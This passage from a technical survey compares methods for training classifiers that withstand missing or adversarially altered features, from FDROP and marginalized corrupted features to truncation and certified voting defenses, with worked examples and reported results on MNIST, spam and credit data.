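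Dekel and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to redundancy. Digit images have many features with overlapping information, so a method that spreads its weight across them has more to gain. The spam result fits this explanation less well than the article implies, because in 2008 they had expected considerable redundancy in the same data. Their method's 2008 advantage over FDROP on spam also disappeared in the new comparison, which used larger training sets, a greedy adversary and their own implementation of FDROP.

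The two new methods' advantage on MNIST may also come partly from knowing the feature values. They trained with the same mutual-information values that limited the test adversary's deletions. FDROP, which has no such values, prepared for an adversary who could delete any K pixels, including the most informative ones. It did as well as the new methods on the spam data, where the values hardly differed, but worse on MNIST, where they differed greatly. A version of FDROP with feature values would have separated the two explanations, but Dekel and colleagues did not test one.

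Their experiment with artificial redundancy offers a partial check. They generated up to 200 points in three dimensions that a plane separates with a clear gap, and turned each point into 40 features, each a different random mixture of the three coordinates. They then added noise that increased from the first feature to the last. Without the noise, any three features would be enough to separate the classes. The linear program was considerably more robust than the SVM, which relied heavily on a few informative features. The linear program only matched FDROP after deletion, despite the high redundancy, but did better after corruption.

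The reported errors are also somewhat too low, because the greedy adversary can miss the worst deletions when features have unequal values. Suppose it can delete features with a total value of up to 4. Three features have values of 3, 2 and 2 and contribute 3.3, 2 and 2 to the margin, while the bias lowers it by 3.5, so the intact margin is 3.8. The greedy adversary deletes the first feature, which has the highest contribution per unit of value, and the remaining budget is too small to delete another. This leaves a margin of 0.5, so the prediction is still right. Deleting the other two features instead would have lowered the margin to −0.2 and made the prediction wrong.

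The greedy choice does at most one feature's contribution less damage than the worst case. This gap hardly matters for images with hundreds of pixels, but it could matter for the breast cancer data, which has ten features. None of the tests includes an adversary who adapts over time. Dekel and colleagues expect a robust spam filter to last longer before spammers force its replacement. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing a sequence of attacks and retrained filters.

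In all the deletion experiments, the main baseline was a linear SVM trained only on examples with no missing features. Outperforming it shows that training for deletion helps, but not that the training has to target the worst case. None of the papers trained a classifier on randomly deleted features, even though FDROP first did well in a test of random deletion.

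## Worst-case training compared with training on random deletions

Seven years after FDROP, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) trained linear classifiers for random deletions and tested them against that method in *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*. They object that worst-case methods are complicated and slow to train, and that the scenario these methods are designed for is unlikely in practice.

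The earlier classifier illustrates how pessimistic the worst case can be when deletions are random. Its four features contribute 3, 2, 1 and −1 to the margin, and there are six ways to delete two of them.

| Deleted features | Margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 0 |

If all pairs are equally likely, the average margin is 2.5 and the average loss is 1/6. In the worst case, the margin is 0 and the loss is 1. Without a bias, deleting K of d features at random leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − K/d of the intact margin, however the contributions are distributed. The worst-case margin is lower than this average unless all the contributions are equal. Random deletion removes the worst pair one time in six in this example, but with dozens of features it almost never removes the worst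 set.

The *Dataset Shift* chapter addresses this by tuning K, down to zero if necessary. A smaller K brings the worst case closer to random deletion. In the example, an adversary with one deletion leaves a margin of 2, close to the average of 2.5 after two random deletions. But choosing K this way requires validation data with realistic deletions, and a designer who has such data can also estimate how often each feature disappears and train for that directly.

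Sometimes these frequencies are easy to measure. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, the longer 2014 version of the work, gives the example of a search engine that drops a feature whenever computing it takes too long. Globerson and Roweis argue that a model of random deletion may be wrong. Their argument is stronger when the designer has no record of past deletions, or when someone can change the pattern of deletions on purpose.

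### Minimising the expected loss

A simple way to train for random deletions is to make several copies of each training example, delete features at random from each copy, and train on all of them. With more copies, the average loss approaches the expected loss under the deletion model. When van der Maaten and colleagues tried this on Amazon book reviews, the error tended to fall as they increased the number of copies to 256. But training time also grows with the number of copies. Their alternative, marginalized corrupted features (MCF), computes the expected loss directly by marginalizing (averaging) over all possible deletions, as if there were infinitely many copies.

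The calculation is simplest for the squared loss, (y − w·x)². Since y is +1 or −1, this equals (1 − margin)². Unlike the hinge loss, it also penalises margins above 1.

Suppose training deletes each feature independently with probability q and divides the surviving values by 1 − q. The altered feature x̃_j is then 0 with probability q and x_j/(1 − q) otherwise. Its mean is x_j, so the average margin stays the same. Its variance is

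x_j²/(1 − q) − x_j² = q/(1 − q) · x_j².

The expected value of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. Because the deletions are independent, the variances of the contributions add up, and the expected loss on one example is

(1 − y·w·x)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ_j w_j²·x_j².

The first term is the ordinary squared loss, and the second is the effect of the deletions. Since w_j²·x_j² is the square of feature j's contribution, random deletion penalises the sum of the squared contributions, whereas FDROP subtracts the K largest contributions from the margin. The squared penalty also applies to features with negative contributions, which FDROP's adversary avoids deleting.

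Over the whole training set, the penalty on weight w_j is

q/(1 − q) · S_j · w_j², where S_j = Σᵢ x_ij².

A word that appears once in each of 1,000 emails therefore has a penalty 100 times as large as a word that appears once in each of 10. This answers Globerson and Roweis's objection that the SVM's penalty does not depend on the data. Adding noise with the same variance to every feature, instead of deleting features, gives the ordinary penalty on ‖w‖².

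Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best weights:

w = (Σᵢ x_i·x_iᵀ + q/(1 − q)·D)⁻¹ · Σᵢ y_i·x_i,

where D is the diagonal matrix with entries S_j. Training only requires solving d linear equations. The 2014 paper prints the factor in this formula as q(1 − q), which is inconsistent with its own table of variances. The mistake matters for large q. At q = 0.9 the correct factor is 9, while the printed one is 0.09.

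Dividing the surviving values by 1 − q keeps the average margin unchanged. If the classifier has no bias term, skipping this step only multiplies the best weights by 1/(1 − q) and leaves the predictions the same.

On the earlier training set, x = (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and −x with label −1, q = ½ gives

w = (1/15, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

These weights are 3/5 of FDROP's weights for K = 1, (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the two classifiers make identical predictions. Any other q between 0 and 1 changes only the length of w. Training on random deletions and training on worst-case deletions both equalise the four contributions here. On larger training sets they generally give different classifiers, because the same weights have to classify examples with different features.

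The exponential loss, e^(−margin), also has a closed form. Writing c_j for the contribution of feature j, its expected value is the product over all features of

q + (1 − q)·e^(−c_j/(1 − q)).

The expected logistic loss, where the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), has no closed form under random deletions. Van der Maaten and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound that replaces e^(−margin) with its expected value, a product with one factor per feature. Computing the gradient takes about twice as long as usual for the exponential loss and ten times as long for the logistic loss.

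MCF can help even when no features are missing at test time. On Amazon product reviews it reduced errors by up to 22%. The best deletion probability q was 0.8 to 0.9, and error rose sharply above 0.9. Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest that few words in a review express an opinion, so heavy deletion stops the classifier from relying on the irrelevant ones. With deletion, the best coefficient for the ordinary penalty on ‖w‖² was often zero.

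### Dropout and the hinge loss

MCF is closely related to dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2012. At each training step, dropout removes randomly chosen inputs or hidden units, the intermediate values that the network computes from its inputs. A linear classifier has no hidden units, so dropout trains it at each step on a copy of an example with a new random set of inputs removed. MCF minimises the average loss over these random deletions without drawing any of them.

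The hinge loss is harder to average over random deletions because it has a corner at a margin of 1. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) gives an upper bound on this average that requires only averages of squares. The paper derives the bound with auxiliary random variables, but elementary algebra leads to the same algorithm.

Write ζ = 1 − y·w·x̃ for the amount by which the margin of an altered example falls short of 1. The hinge loss is max(0, ζ) = (ζ + |ζ|)/2. For any positive number a,

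|ζ| ≤ ζ²/(2a) + a/2,

with equality when a = |ζ|. Replacing |ζ| by the right-hand side leaves only ζ and ζ², whose averages are known from the squared loss. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. For each example, set a to the square root of the average of ζ² under the current weights. This gives the lowest bound.
2. Keep these values fixed and find the weights that minimise the bound plus the penalty on ‖w‖². This is a squared-loss problem in which examples with a large a count for less.

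With the best a, the bound on the expected hinge loss of one example is

½·[1 − M + √((1 − M)² + q/(1 − q)·Σ_j c_j²)],

where M is the intact margin. If q = 0, this is exactly the ordinary hinge loss. As q grows, examples with margins well above 1 also have a positive loss unless their contributions are small and numerous. The bound is convex in the weights, like FDROP's worst-case hinge loss.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, extended the method to an SVM with one layer of hidden units. They still delete inputs and approximate the effect of the deletions on the hidden units with a linear function.

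### The comparison on MNIST

Both groups used all 60,000 MNIST training images and all ten digits, far more data than in the first FDROP experiments. They deleted a given percentage of the pixels at random from the 10,000 test images. For each percentage, they chose q and the other penalties on a small validation set with the same percentage of pixels deleted.

With half of the pixels deleted, MCF reduced the error by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss, compared with training on intact images with the same loss. The logistic version had a lower error than FDROP at every deletion level, but the other two did so only when many pixels were missing. FDROP improved only modestly on an ordinary SVM. Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that it is better to train for the average case than for the worst case.

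The logistic classifier differs from FDROP in its loss as well as its training method, since FDROP uses the hinge loss. The difference in loss does not explain why FDROP did worse, because among the classifiers trained on intact images, the one with the hinge loss did best on this data.

The dropout SVM allows a cleaner comparison because it also uses the hinge loss. It had a lower error than FDROP and the ordinary SVM when more than 10% of the pixels were missing, and it outperformed all the competing methods most clearly above 50%. Adding hidden units lowered the error further in the 2015 experiments. With hidden units, training on deletions improved accuracy when more than 20% of the pixels were missing.

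The tests may still understate how well FDROP can perform. The groups' descriptions of their tuning mention q and the penalties but not K, which strongly affects FDROP's performance. The training set was also very large, and Quiñonero Candela and colleagues' volume had warned against too much caution in that case. Even so, two different ways of averaging over deletions did better than FDROP under random deletion, the condition in which FDROP had first outperformed the SVM on digits.

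### Why random tests do not settle the adversarial case

All four papers on MCF and dropout SVMs delete test pixels only at random, and none includes an adversary like the one Dekel and colleagues simulated in 2008.

A low average loss puts only a weak limit on the worst-case loss. If all sets of K features are equally likely to be deleted, the worst-case loss can be as high as the average loss multiplied by the number of sets. The four-feature example reaches this limit, since the average loss is 1/6, there are six pairs, and the worst-case loss is 1. With ten deletions among 57 features, the multiplier is 43 billion. A random test will almost never include the worst deletions for any image. A low worst-case loss does guarantee a low average loss, because the average can never exceed the worst case.

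Training on random deletions should nevertheless give some protection against an adversary. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the damage from the K most harmful deletions is at most

√(K · Σ_j c_j²).

MCF with the squared loss penalises exactly this sum of squares, and the bound for the dropout SVM also contains it. In the example, the sum is 15 and K = 2, so the limit is about 5.5, close to the actual damage of 5. But the protection is indirect, and training may leave a large sum of squares on a few examples if that lowers the average loss on the others. An adversary can then defeat the classifier on those few examples.

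FDROP's dual also describes training on random deletions, but it uses the most damaging probabilities for each example, whereas MCF and the dropout SVM used the same probability q for every pixel of every image in the MNIST experiments. A spammer's choices are more like the deletions in FDROP's dual. Measuring how this difference affects accuracy would require testing classifiers trained in both ways on the same deliberately chosen deletions.

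Training on random deletions has less theory behind it than worst-case training. McAllester, whose theorem underlies the guarantee for Dekel and colleagues' linear program, derived a bound in 2013 for linear classifiers trained on random deletions. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* notes that no general bound yet covered the other kinds of corruption it studies.

### Varying the caution with the input

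FDROP and MCF apply one fixed set of weights to every input, so they are equally cautious with each one. *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* (Liu, Zachariah and Stoica, 2019) presents a method that instead adjusts its caution according to the available features. The method predicts a number rather than a class, and it assumes that the missing features are known in advance. For example, a doctor making an early assessment knows which test results will arrive too late.

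They combine two linear predictors. The "optimistic" one minimises the average squared error using only the available features. This is equivalent to filling in the missing features with their best linear estimates, and it can lead to large errors when the true values are extreme. The "conservative" predictor has to make errors that are uncorrelated with the missing features in the training data. This protects it against extreme values but makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. The final predictor uses the weights

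w(x) = (1 − p(x))·w_o + p(x)·w_c,

where w_o and w_c are the optimistic and conservative weights, and p(x) is the estimated probability that the missing features are extreme, given the available ones.

In simulations with 1,000 training examples, the conservative predictor had 87% less squared error than the optimistic one on extreme cases, but twice as much on ordinary cases. The combination had 71% less error on extreme cases and 30% more on ordinary cases.

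Liu and his co-authors also predicted daily nitrogen oxide levels from the previous 28 days of nitrogen oxide and ozone measurements, with the current day's ozone level missing. The combination lowered the error by 11.4% on days with extreme ozone levels and raised it by only 0.4% on other days. The purely conservative predictor lowered the error by 24.7% on the extreme days but raised it by 3.5% on other days.

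This approach works only if the available features give some warning that the missing ones are unusual.

### People who withhold unfavourable information

Some deletions are deliberate but not meant to cause errors. American colleges generally accept either of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers applicants who take both tests and report only the better result. A college cannot distinguish them from applicants who took only one.

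Every applicant wants to be accepted, so applicants have no reason to hide features that help them. If a qualified applicant gets in by hiding a low score, the college has avoided a mistake. Errors come only from unqualified applicants who get in this way. FDROP would also guard against qualified applicants hiding their best scores. However, applicants can withhold any number of features, while FDROP's adversary can delete at most K.

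If the training data had no missing values, the college could reject every incomplete application. But some applicants leave out a score because they never took the test. Suppose the college would like to accept someone who took only the ACT and did well, but reject someone with the same ACT score and a low SAT score. The second applicant would hide the SAT score and be admitted, so the college has to accept both or reject both.

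Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding a feature can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. The search can be restricted to truthful classifiers because any other classifier can be converted into a truthful one with the same outcomes. This is done by working out what each applicant would report to the original classifier and assigning the resulting decision to their complete application.

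They propose three ways to train one:

- MINCUT treats each possible application as a point in a network. Accepting or rejecting it has a cost equal to the resulting errors, and links of infinite cost rule out decisions that would reward withholding. A standard minimum-cut algorithm then finds the best classifier if the designer knows how common each application is. With many features, most new applications do not match any in the training data, and the method overfits.
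- Hill-climbing trains separate classifiers on different subsets of the features and accepts an applicant if any of them does. Reporting more features only gives an applicant more chances. Training updates each classifier in turn on the examples that all the others reject.
- Incentive-compatible logistic regression uses a linear score. All features are zero or positive, a missing feature counts as zero, and no feature may have a negative weight. Withholding a feature can therefore only lower the score.

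The last method would ignore any feature that counts against an applicant, such as debt. To use it, the designer can add a reversed copy, for example a maximum amount minus the applicant's debt. Hiding the debt then forfeits the credit for having little of it. (The published pseudocode also prevents the intercept, or bias, from becoming negative. This must be a slip, since every score would then be at least zero and the classifier would accept everyone.)

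Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants. They first removed 20% of the values at random to simulate gaps that applicants did not create on purpose. The table compares incentive-compatible logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the feature's average or most common value. Both used all the features, divided into ranges.

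| Data | Ordinary, honest reports | Ordinary, strategic reports | Incentive-compatible, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Protection against withholding lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 3 percentage points when all applicants report honestly, and raises it by 8 to 27 points when they withhold strategically. On the Polish and Taiwanese data, the ordinary classifier does no better than guessing when applicants withhold strategically.

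Filling in missing values is sometimes enough. With only four features and no division into ranges, ordinary logistic regression matched hill-climbing on the Australian and Polish data, even when applicants reported strategically. The filled-in values happened to count against applicants, so they generally had no reason to hide anything.

Truthful classifiers can disadvantage people who really lack some of the requested information, such as immigrants with no credit history in their new country. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, because if an application with no information could succeed, everyone could succeed by submitting one.

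## What a linear score cannot do, and what replaces it

Krishnaswamy and colleagues needed reversed copies of features such as debt because a missing value counted as zero, and zero debt is favorable. FDROP and the linear program have the same weakness, since the meaning of zero depends on the feature's scale.

### Zero depends on the scale

Suppose a diagnosis system has a weight of 1 on body temperature in degrees Celsius and a bias of −38. If a reading of 39 goes missing and is replaced by zero, the score drops by 39, which outweighs every other feature. If we instead record temperature as degrees above 37, the bias becomes −1 and scores on complete records stay the same, but losing the same reading lowers the score by only 2.

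Digit images usually store ink as 1 and background as 0, so deletion erases ink. If the values are swapped, deletion adds ink. An ordinary SVM with an unpenalised bias makes the same predictions in both cases, because flipping the sign of every weight and adjusting the bias undoes the swap. FDROP generally gives two different classifiers, because it is trained to withstand erased ink in one case and added ink in the other.

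Subtracting each feature's average makes zero stand for a typical value, which suits blood test results but not text. An email with a few hundred different words would then have up to 206,908 non-zero features, and the adversary could delete the evidence provided by a word's absence.

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) gave missing pixels their own code. They store a pixel of brightness s with its reversed copy, as the pair (s, 1 − s), and a missing pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. They used the code in neural networks, but it would help a linear classifier too. With weights u and v on the two entries, a pixel adds v + (u − v)·s to the score and a missing pixel adds nothing, so a missing pixel counts the same as a pixel of brightness v/(v − u). Training can choose that brightness for each pixel. FDROP's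 adversary would still only have to sort the pixels by the sum of their two contributions.

### Weights that depend on what is missing

Choosing a better value to stand in for a missing feature does not change a linear score's weights on the other features. Suppose sensor 1 reads y + n, where y is the label and n is interference of +3 or −3 with equal probability. Sensor 2 reads n alone, and sensor 3 independently matches the label 80% of the time. When all three work, subtracting the second reading from the first gives the label exactly. If sensor 1 fails, the best rule is to follow sensor 3 and ignore sensor 2.

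No fixed weights can both classify every complete input correctly and follow sensor 3 when sensor 1 reads zero. The first requires w₁ > 3·|w₁ + w₂| + |w₃|, and the second requires w₃ > 3·|w₂|. Together these give w₁ > 3·(|w₁ + w₂| + |w₂|) ≥ 3·w₁, which is impossible for a positive w₁. Adding a bias only makes both requirements stricter.

Rostamizadeh, Agarwal and Bartlett (2011), in *Learning with Missing Features*, let the weights depend on which features are present. Let z_j be 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is missing. Their simplest predictor uses the weights

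w(z) = A·z,

where A is a d × d matrix and its entry A_ij says how much the presence of feature j adds to the weight of feature i. For the three sensors, a suitable choice is w₁ = z₂, w₂ = −z₁ and w₃ = ½. The classifier then uses sensors 1 and 2 only as a pair. It is always right when both work, and it follows sensor 3 when either one fails.

The score is linear in A, so the hinge loss is convex in A and gradient steps can train A. After an example with a positive loss, the step adds η·y·x_i·z_j to each entry A_ij, where η is the step size and missing features count as zero. This is the perceptron update with a matrix in place of a vector. The same form covers a sensor network in which the average of a failed sensor's neighbours replaces its reading.

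The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the examples and the missing features. After T examples, the total loss is at most 3·R·G·√T more than that of the best fixed matrix of size at most R, where G limits the size of the gradients, so the average excess shrinks like 1/√T. Rostamizadeh and colleagues also considered a separate weight vector for each of the 2^d patterns of missing features. They proved that any algorithm's worst-case excess loss then grows exponentially with d.

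Unlike FDROP, this method competes with the best matrix for the deletions that actually occurred and doesn't protect against worse ones. It also requires knowing which features are missing, so it suits a clinic better than a spam filter.

Some deletions make errors unavoidable for any classifier. Suppose a spam email contains the words A, B and C, and a legitimate one contains A, B and D. Deleting C from the first and D from the second leaves only A and B in both. With no redundant features to distinguish the emails, any rule, linear or not, must get one of them wrong.

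### One unlimited value

Deletion and bounded replacement limit the damage that one feature can do. If the adversary can choose any value, it can reverse the prediction by changing a single feature with a non-zero weight. In the example worked by hand, FDROP's weights for K = 1 were (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gave a margin of 4/3 on x = (3, 1, 1, 1). Changing the last feature from 1 to −4 lowers the margin to −1/3. If that feature's weight were smaller but still non-zero, the adversary could reverse the prediction with a larger change.

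Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, give ½ as the lowest error a linear classifier can achieve under such an attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this. Any linear classifier with a non-zero weight has an error of 1, because the adversary can make it misclassify every input.

### Why kernels do not fit

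The usual way to make an SVM non-linear is to use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The SVM's dual uses the training examples only through their inner products, so the same algorithm can train a non-linear classifier if k(x_i, x_j) replaces each inner product. But the inner products in FDROP's dual involve partly deleted examples, and the deletions are also unknowns. According to the chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, solving for the classifier and the deletions together would typically not be a convex problem with a non-linear kernel, and the details would depend on the kernel.

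Sorting also stops working. Consider the score

3·(x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂) + x₃ + x₄,

which a second-degree polynomial kernel can represent, and a positive example with all four features equal to 1. The score is 5. Deleting feature 1 alone changes nothing, because feature 2 still supplies the 3, and the reverse is also true. Deleting feature 3 or feature 4 lowers the score by 1. With K = 2, sorting by individual damage picks features 3 and 4 and leaves a score of 3, but deleting features 1 and 2 leaves only 2.

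Finding the worst deletions for a quadratic score is NP-hard in general. Given any graph, let the score be the sum of x_i + x_j − x_i·x_j over its edges (i, j). If every feature is 1, an edge's term drops to zero only when the adversary deletes both of its endpoints, so choosing the worst K deletions is the densest k-subgraph problem. With a linear score, that problem appeared only when all examples had to share the same deletions, but with a quadratic score it appears even for a single example.

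The formulation of Teo and colleagues allows kernels and stays convex, because the score of an altered input is linear in the classifier even if it is not linear in the input. Its dual has one variable for each alteration of each example, which can mean billions of variables per email.

Their algorithm avoids writing most of these down. For each example, it searches for the alteration with the largest loss under the current classifier. If that loss exceeds the loss of every alteration already on the example's list by more than a tolerance, it adds the alteration to the list and solves the problem again using only the listed alterations. It stops when a full pass through the data adds no alterations.

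Finding the worst alteration for a non-linear score remains unsolved. Teo and colleagues used a non-linear kernel only for digit images with 20 possible alterations, and FSCALE's sorting relies on a linear score. One could still train a kernel classifier against deletions found by a heuristic search, but the training loss would no longer be an upper bound on the damage.

### Discarding the extremes

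Delgosha and colleagues keep the weights but change how the classifier combines the features. Their truncated inner product drops the k largest and k smallest products w_j·x_j and sums the rest, where k is less than half the number of features.

Suppose a positive example has seven features and k = 1.

| | Products | Plain sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 | 8 | 6 |
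| One feature changed | −100, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 | −95 | 3 |
| Two features changed | −100, −100, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 | −197 | −99 |

One extreme value reverses the sign of the plain sum, but truncation discards that value. The truncated sum still falls from 6 to 3, because the adversary has removed the largest product and truncation then discards one of the 2s as the new largest. Two changes exceed the budget, and one of the extreme values remains in the truncated sum.

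Changing k products can lower the value at each position in the sorted list no further than the value originally k places below it, so the worst attack leaves the sum of the d − 2k smallest original products.

That sum is also the margin a plain linear classifier keeps when FDROP's adversary deletes exactly 2k features. Training FDROP with K = 2k therefore minimises the usual penalty plus the worst-case hinge loss of a *truncated* classifier against an adversary that can set k features to any value. FDROP's weights from the earlier K = 2 example, (1/6, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), make all four products ½ on x = (3, 1, 1, 1). With k = 1, the truncated sum is 1, and it stays at 1 whatever value the adversary gives any one feature. The plain sum was 2, so truncation reduces the margin here even without an attack.

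Delgosha and colleagues prove that, with up to k changes, the truncated sum differs from the intact plain sum by at most 8k times the largest absolute product. The argument from the sorted list reduces this limit to 2k times that product.

They also write, citing earlier work, that any piecewise linear classifier fails completely against these attacks, including neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Truncation is a counterexample, because the value at each position in a sorted list is a piecewise linear function of the entries, and a ReLU network can compute it. Networks trained in the usual way can still be as fragile as a linear score.

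### How many changes truncation can absorb

Delgosha and colleagues look for the best possible defense in a simple model of the data, where the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each feature is the label times a fixed mean plus Gaussian noise. They scale the problem so that the best classifier has an error of 15.9% when nobody attacks.

In the simplest case, all features are equally informative, with mean 1/√d and independent noise of variance 1. The best weights are then equal, and the score on a positive example averages 1. Each product is about 1/√d, so flipping the score's sign takes on the order of √d changes, which explains the √d threshold described earlier. With far fewer changes than that, truncation brings the error back to 15.9% as d grows.

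An adversary that can change more than √d of the d features can erase the label from the data. It leaves a feature alone if the value is at least as likely under the wrong label as under the right one. Otherwise, it keeps the value with probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods, and replaces it with a random number the rest of the time. The features then have the same distribution under both labels. With 784 features, this strategy changes about 22 per input on average.

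The positive result applies to very large inputs, and truncation tolerates much less corruption at the size of a digit image. Changing five features has the same effect as removing the ten largest products. With 784 features, that lowers the average score from 1 to about 0.07 and raises the error to about 47%, even though five is well below √784 = 28.

When features differ in strength, erasing a group of them takes a budget of roughly the sum of their signal-to-noise ratios. For a given accuracy without an attack, the sum over all features is largest, at √d, when they are equally informative. This supports Dekel and colleagues' emphasis on redundancy. If a small group of features carries much of the information, the adversary can erase that group first, and the error may rise gradually with the budget instead of jumping at a threshold.

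The classifier should then drop the strongest features before truncating, a step that Delgosha and colleagues call filtration. Suppose 100 features with a mean of 0.07 each carry about half of the squared signal, and a huge number of weak features carry the rest. If the classifier uses the weights that are best without an attack, an adversary with 50 changes can in effect remove every strong feature that happens to support the right label. The strong features that support the wrong label remain, and the average score falls from 1 to about −2. If the classifier drops all 100 strong features, its error is only about 24%, because 50 changes hardly affect the sum of so many weak ones.

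The paper's filtration example is less convincing. One strong feature has a mean of d^(−1/3), and the paper's bound allows a budget of about d^(1/3) if that feature is kept and about √d if it is removed. The difference comes from the bound, which treats every change as if it affected the largest product. The adversary can exploit a single strong feature only once, so keeping it does little harm.

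*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extends truncation to other kinds of noise. The classifier computes the log-likelihood ratio between the two labels for each feature's value, then takes the truncated sum of these ratios.

Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues returned to the Gaussian model in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) and proved that filtration need not be a separate step. As d grows, truncated linear classifiers tolerate nearly as large a budget as any classifier, provided training chooses the best weights against the attack. They also put truncation into the first layer of a neural network and trained it on attacked images, using a random search to find damaging pixel changes. The altered pixels could go up to 100 times beyond their normal range.

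On MNIST, the truncated network classified 98.7% of unaltered images correctly. With five pixels changed, its accuracy was 93.6% when the attack had 300 attempts per image, 89.7% with 1,000 and 81.8% with 5,000. The same network without truncation scored 0% even after training on attacked images. Truncation helped, but accuracy kept falling as the attack got more attempts, so each figure under attack is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

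Measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack as well as its length. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists a network with 60.9% accuracy against one sparse attack and 41.6% against another with the same budget.

### Voting over masked copies

A certified defense proves robustness instead of searching for attacks. For each input, it computes a number k such that changing any k features, to any values, cannot alter the prediction. Levine and Feizi obtain this guarantee by deleting features at random. Their method makes many copies of an image, keeps only r randomly chosen pixels in each and marks the others as missing. A neural network trained on images masked in the same way classifies each copy, and the method predicts the most common class.

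If an adversary changes ρ pixels, a copy is affected only if it keeps at least one of them. The probability of that is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, r)/C(d, r),

where C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from d. All the other copies look exactly the same as before, so no class can gain or lose more than a share Δ of the votes. If the winning class has a share above ½ + Δ, it still wins after the attack.

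For a digit image with r = 45, changing eight pixels gives Δ = 0.378, so the winner needs at least 87.8% of the votes. Changing twelve raises Δ above ½, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes each vote less accurate. Accuracy on MNIST was 32% with five pixels per copy and 98.8% with 100, but with 100 the median certificate fell from eight pixels to four.

Testing every possible set of pixels would take too long, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote shares from 10,000 copies, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Marking the missing pixels clearly also helps. A competing method from the same year replaced them with random values, which hid which pixels were genuine, and its median certificate on MNIST was four pixels, compared with eight for Levine and Feizi's method.

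Random deletion can give a worst-case guarantee here because, unlike MCF and the dropout SVM, this defense also deletes features at random when classifying. The adversary has already made its changes by then, so most votes are based only on features it didn't change.

The proof that this method is robust compares only copies that contain no altered pixel, so it holds however large the alteration is. This contradicts Beliaev and colleagues, who write that the robustness vanishes when pixels can leave their normal range, although they could not run that test.

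### Voting over separate models

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) instead divides the features among T models, with no feature shared between models. Each model trains only on its own features and casts one vote, so one altered feature can change at most one vote. Suppose 45 of 60 models vote for "4" and 10 vote for "9". Each altered feature can reduce the 35-vote lead by at most two, so altering 17 features cannot reverse the result.

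With more than two classes, some models vote for neither of the two leading classes. A second round can use these models' votes, because in it every model votes for whichever of the two leaders it scores higher. This raised the median certificate on MNIST from 9 pixels to 12.

The certificates are deterministic and also cover changes to the training data. A faulty sensor that corrupts one feature in every training and test example counts as a single change. This method does not need to find the worst shared deletions, which FDROP's adversary had no efficient way to do.

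The table compares the methods. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. A median certificate of 8 means that, for at least half of the test images, the method's answer is correct and provably stays the same when any eight or fewer pixels change.

| Method | Data | Accuracy without an attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
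| Masked copies, Levine and Feizi | MNIST | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| | ImageNet | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| Masked copies with a later, tighter proof | MNIST | 93.1% | 10 pixels |
| | CIFAR-10 | 64.7% | 10 pixels |
| Separate models, Hammoudeh and Lowd | MNIST | 87.2% | 12 pixels |
| | CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 13 pixels |

Hammoudeh and Lowd reach the largest certificates by giving up accuracy, but at a median certificate of 10 pixels their method is also more accurate than masked copies, with 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10. It certifies a CIFAR-10 image in about 7 milliseconds, while the version of masked copies with the tighter proof classifies up to 100,000 copies and takes 5.4 seconds. With 180 models, they certify 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 24 pixels.

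Dividing the features among models also loses information that exists only in combinations of features. If sensors 1 and 2 from the earlier example belonged to different models, neither model could cancel the interference. Each model needs enough evidence from its own features, so the method depends on redundancy as much as FDROP does. On weather data with 128 features, the median certificate covers four features.

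### Proofs for a single network

Other methods try to prove that a single network, without voting, withstands changes to a few pixels. A digit image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one at a time. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) instead checks larger sets that together contain every set of three. A set of 50 pixels contains 19,600 sets of three, so a little over 4,000 such sets could be enough in principle. But the network must then withstand changes to all 50 pixels at once, which is harder to prove.

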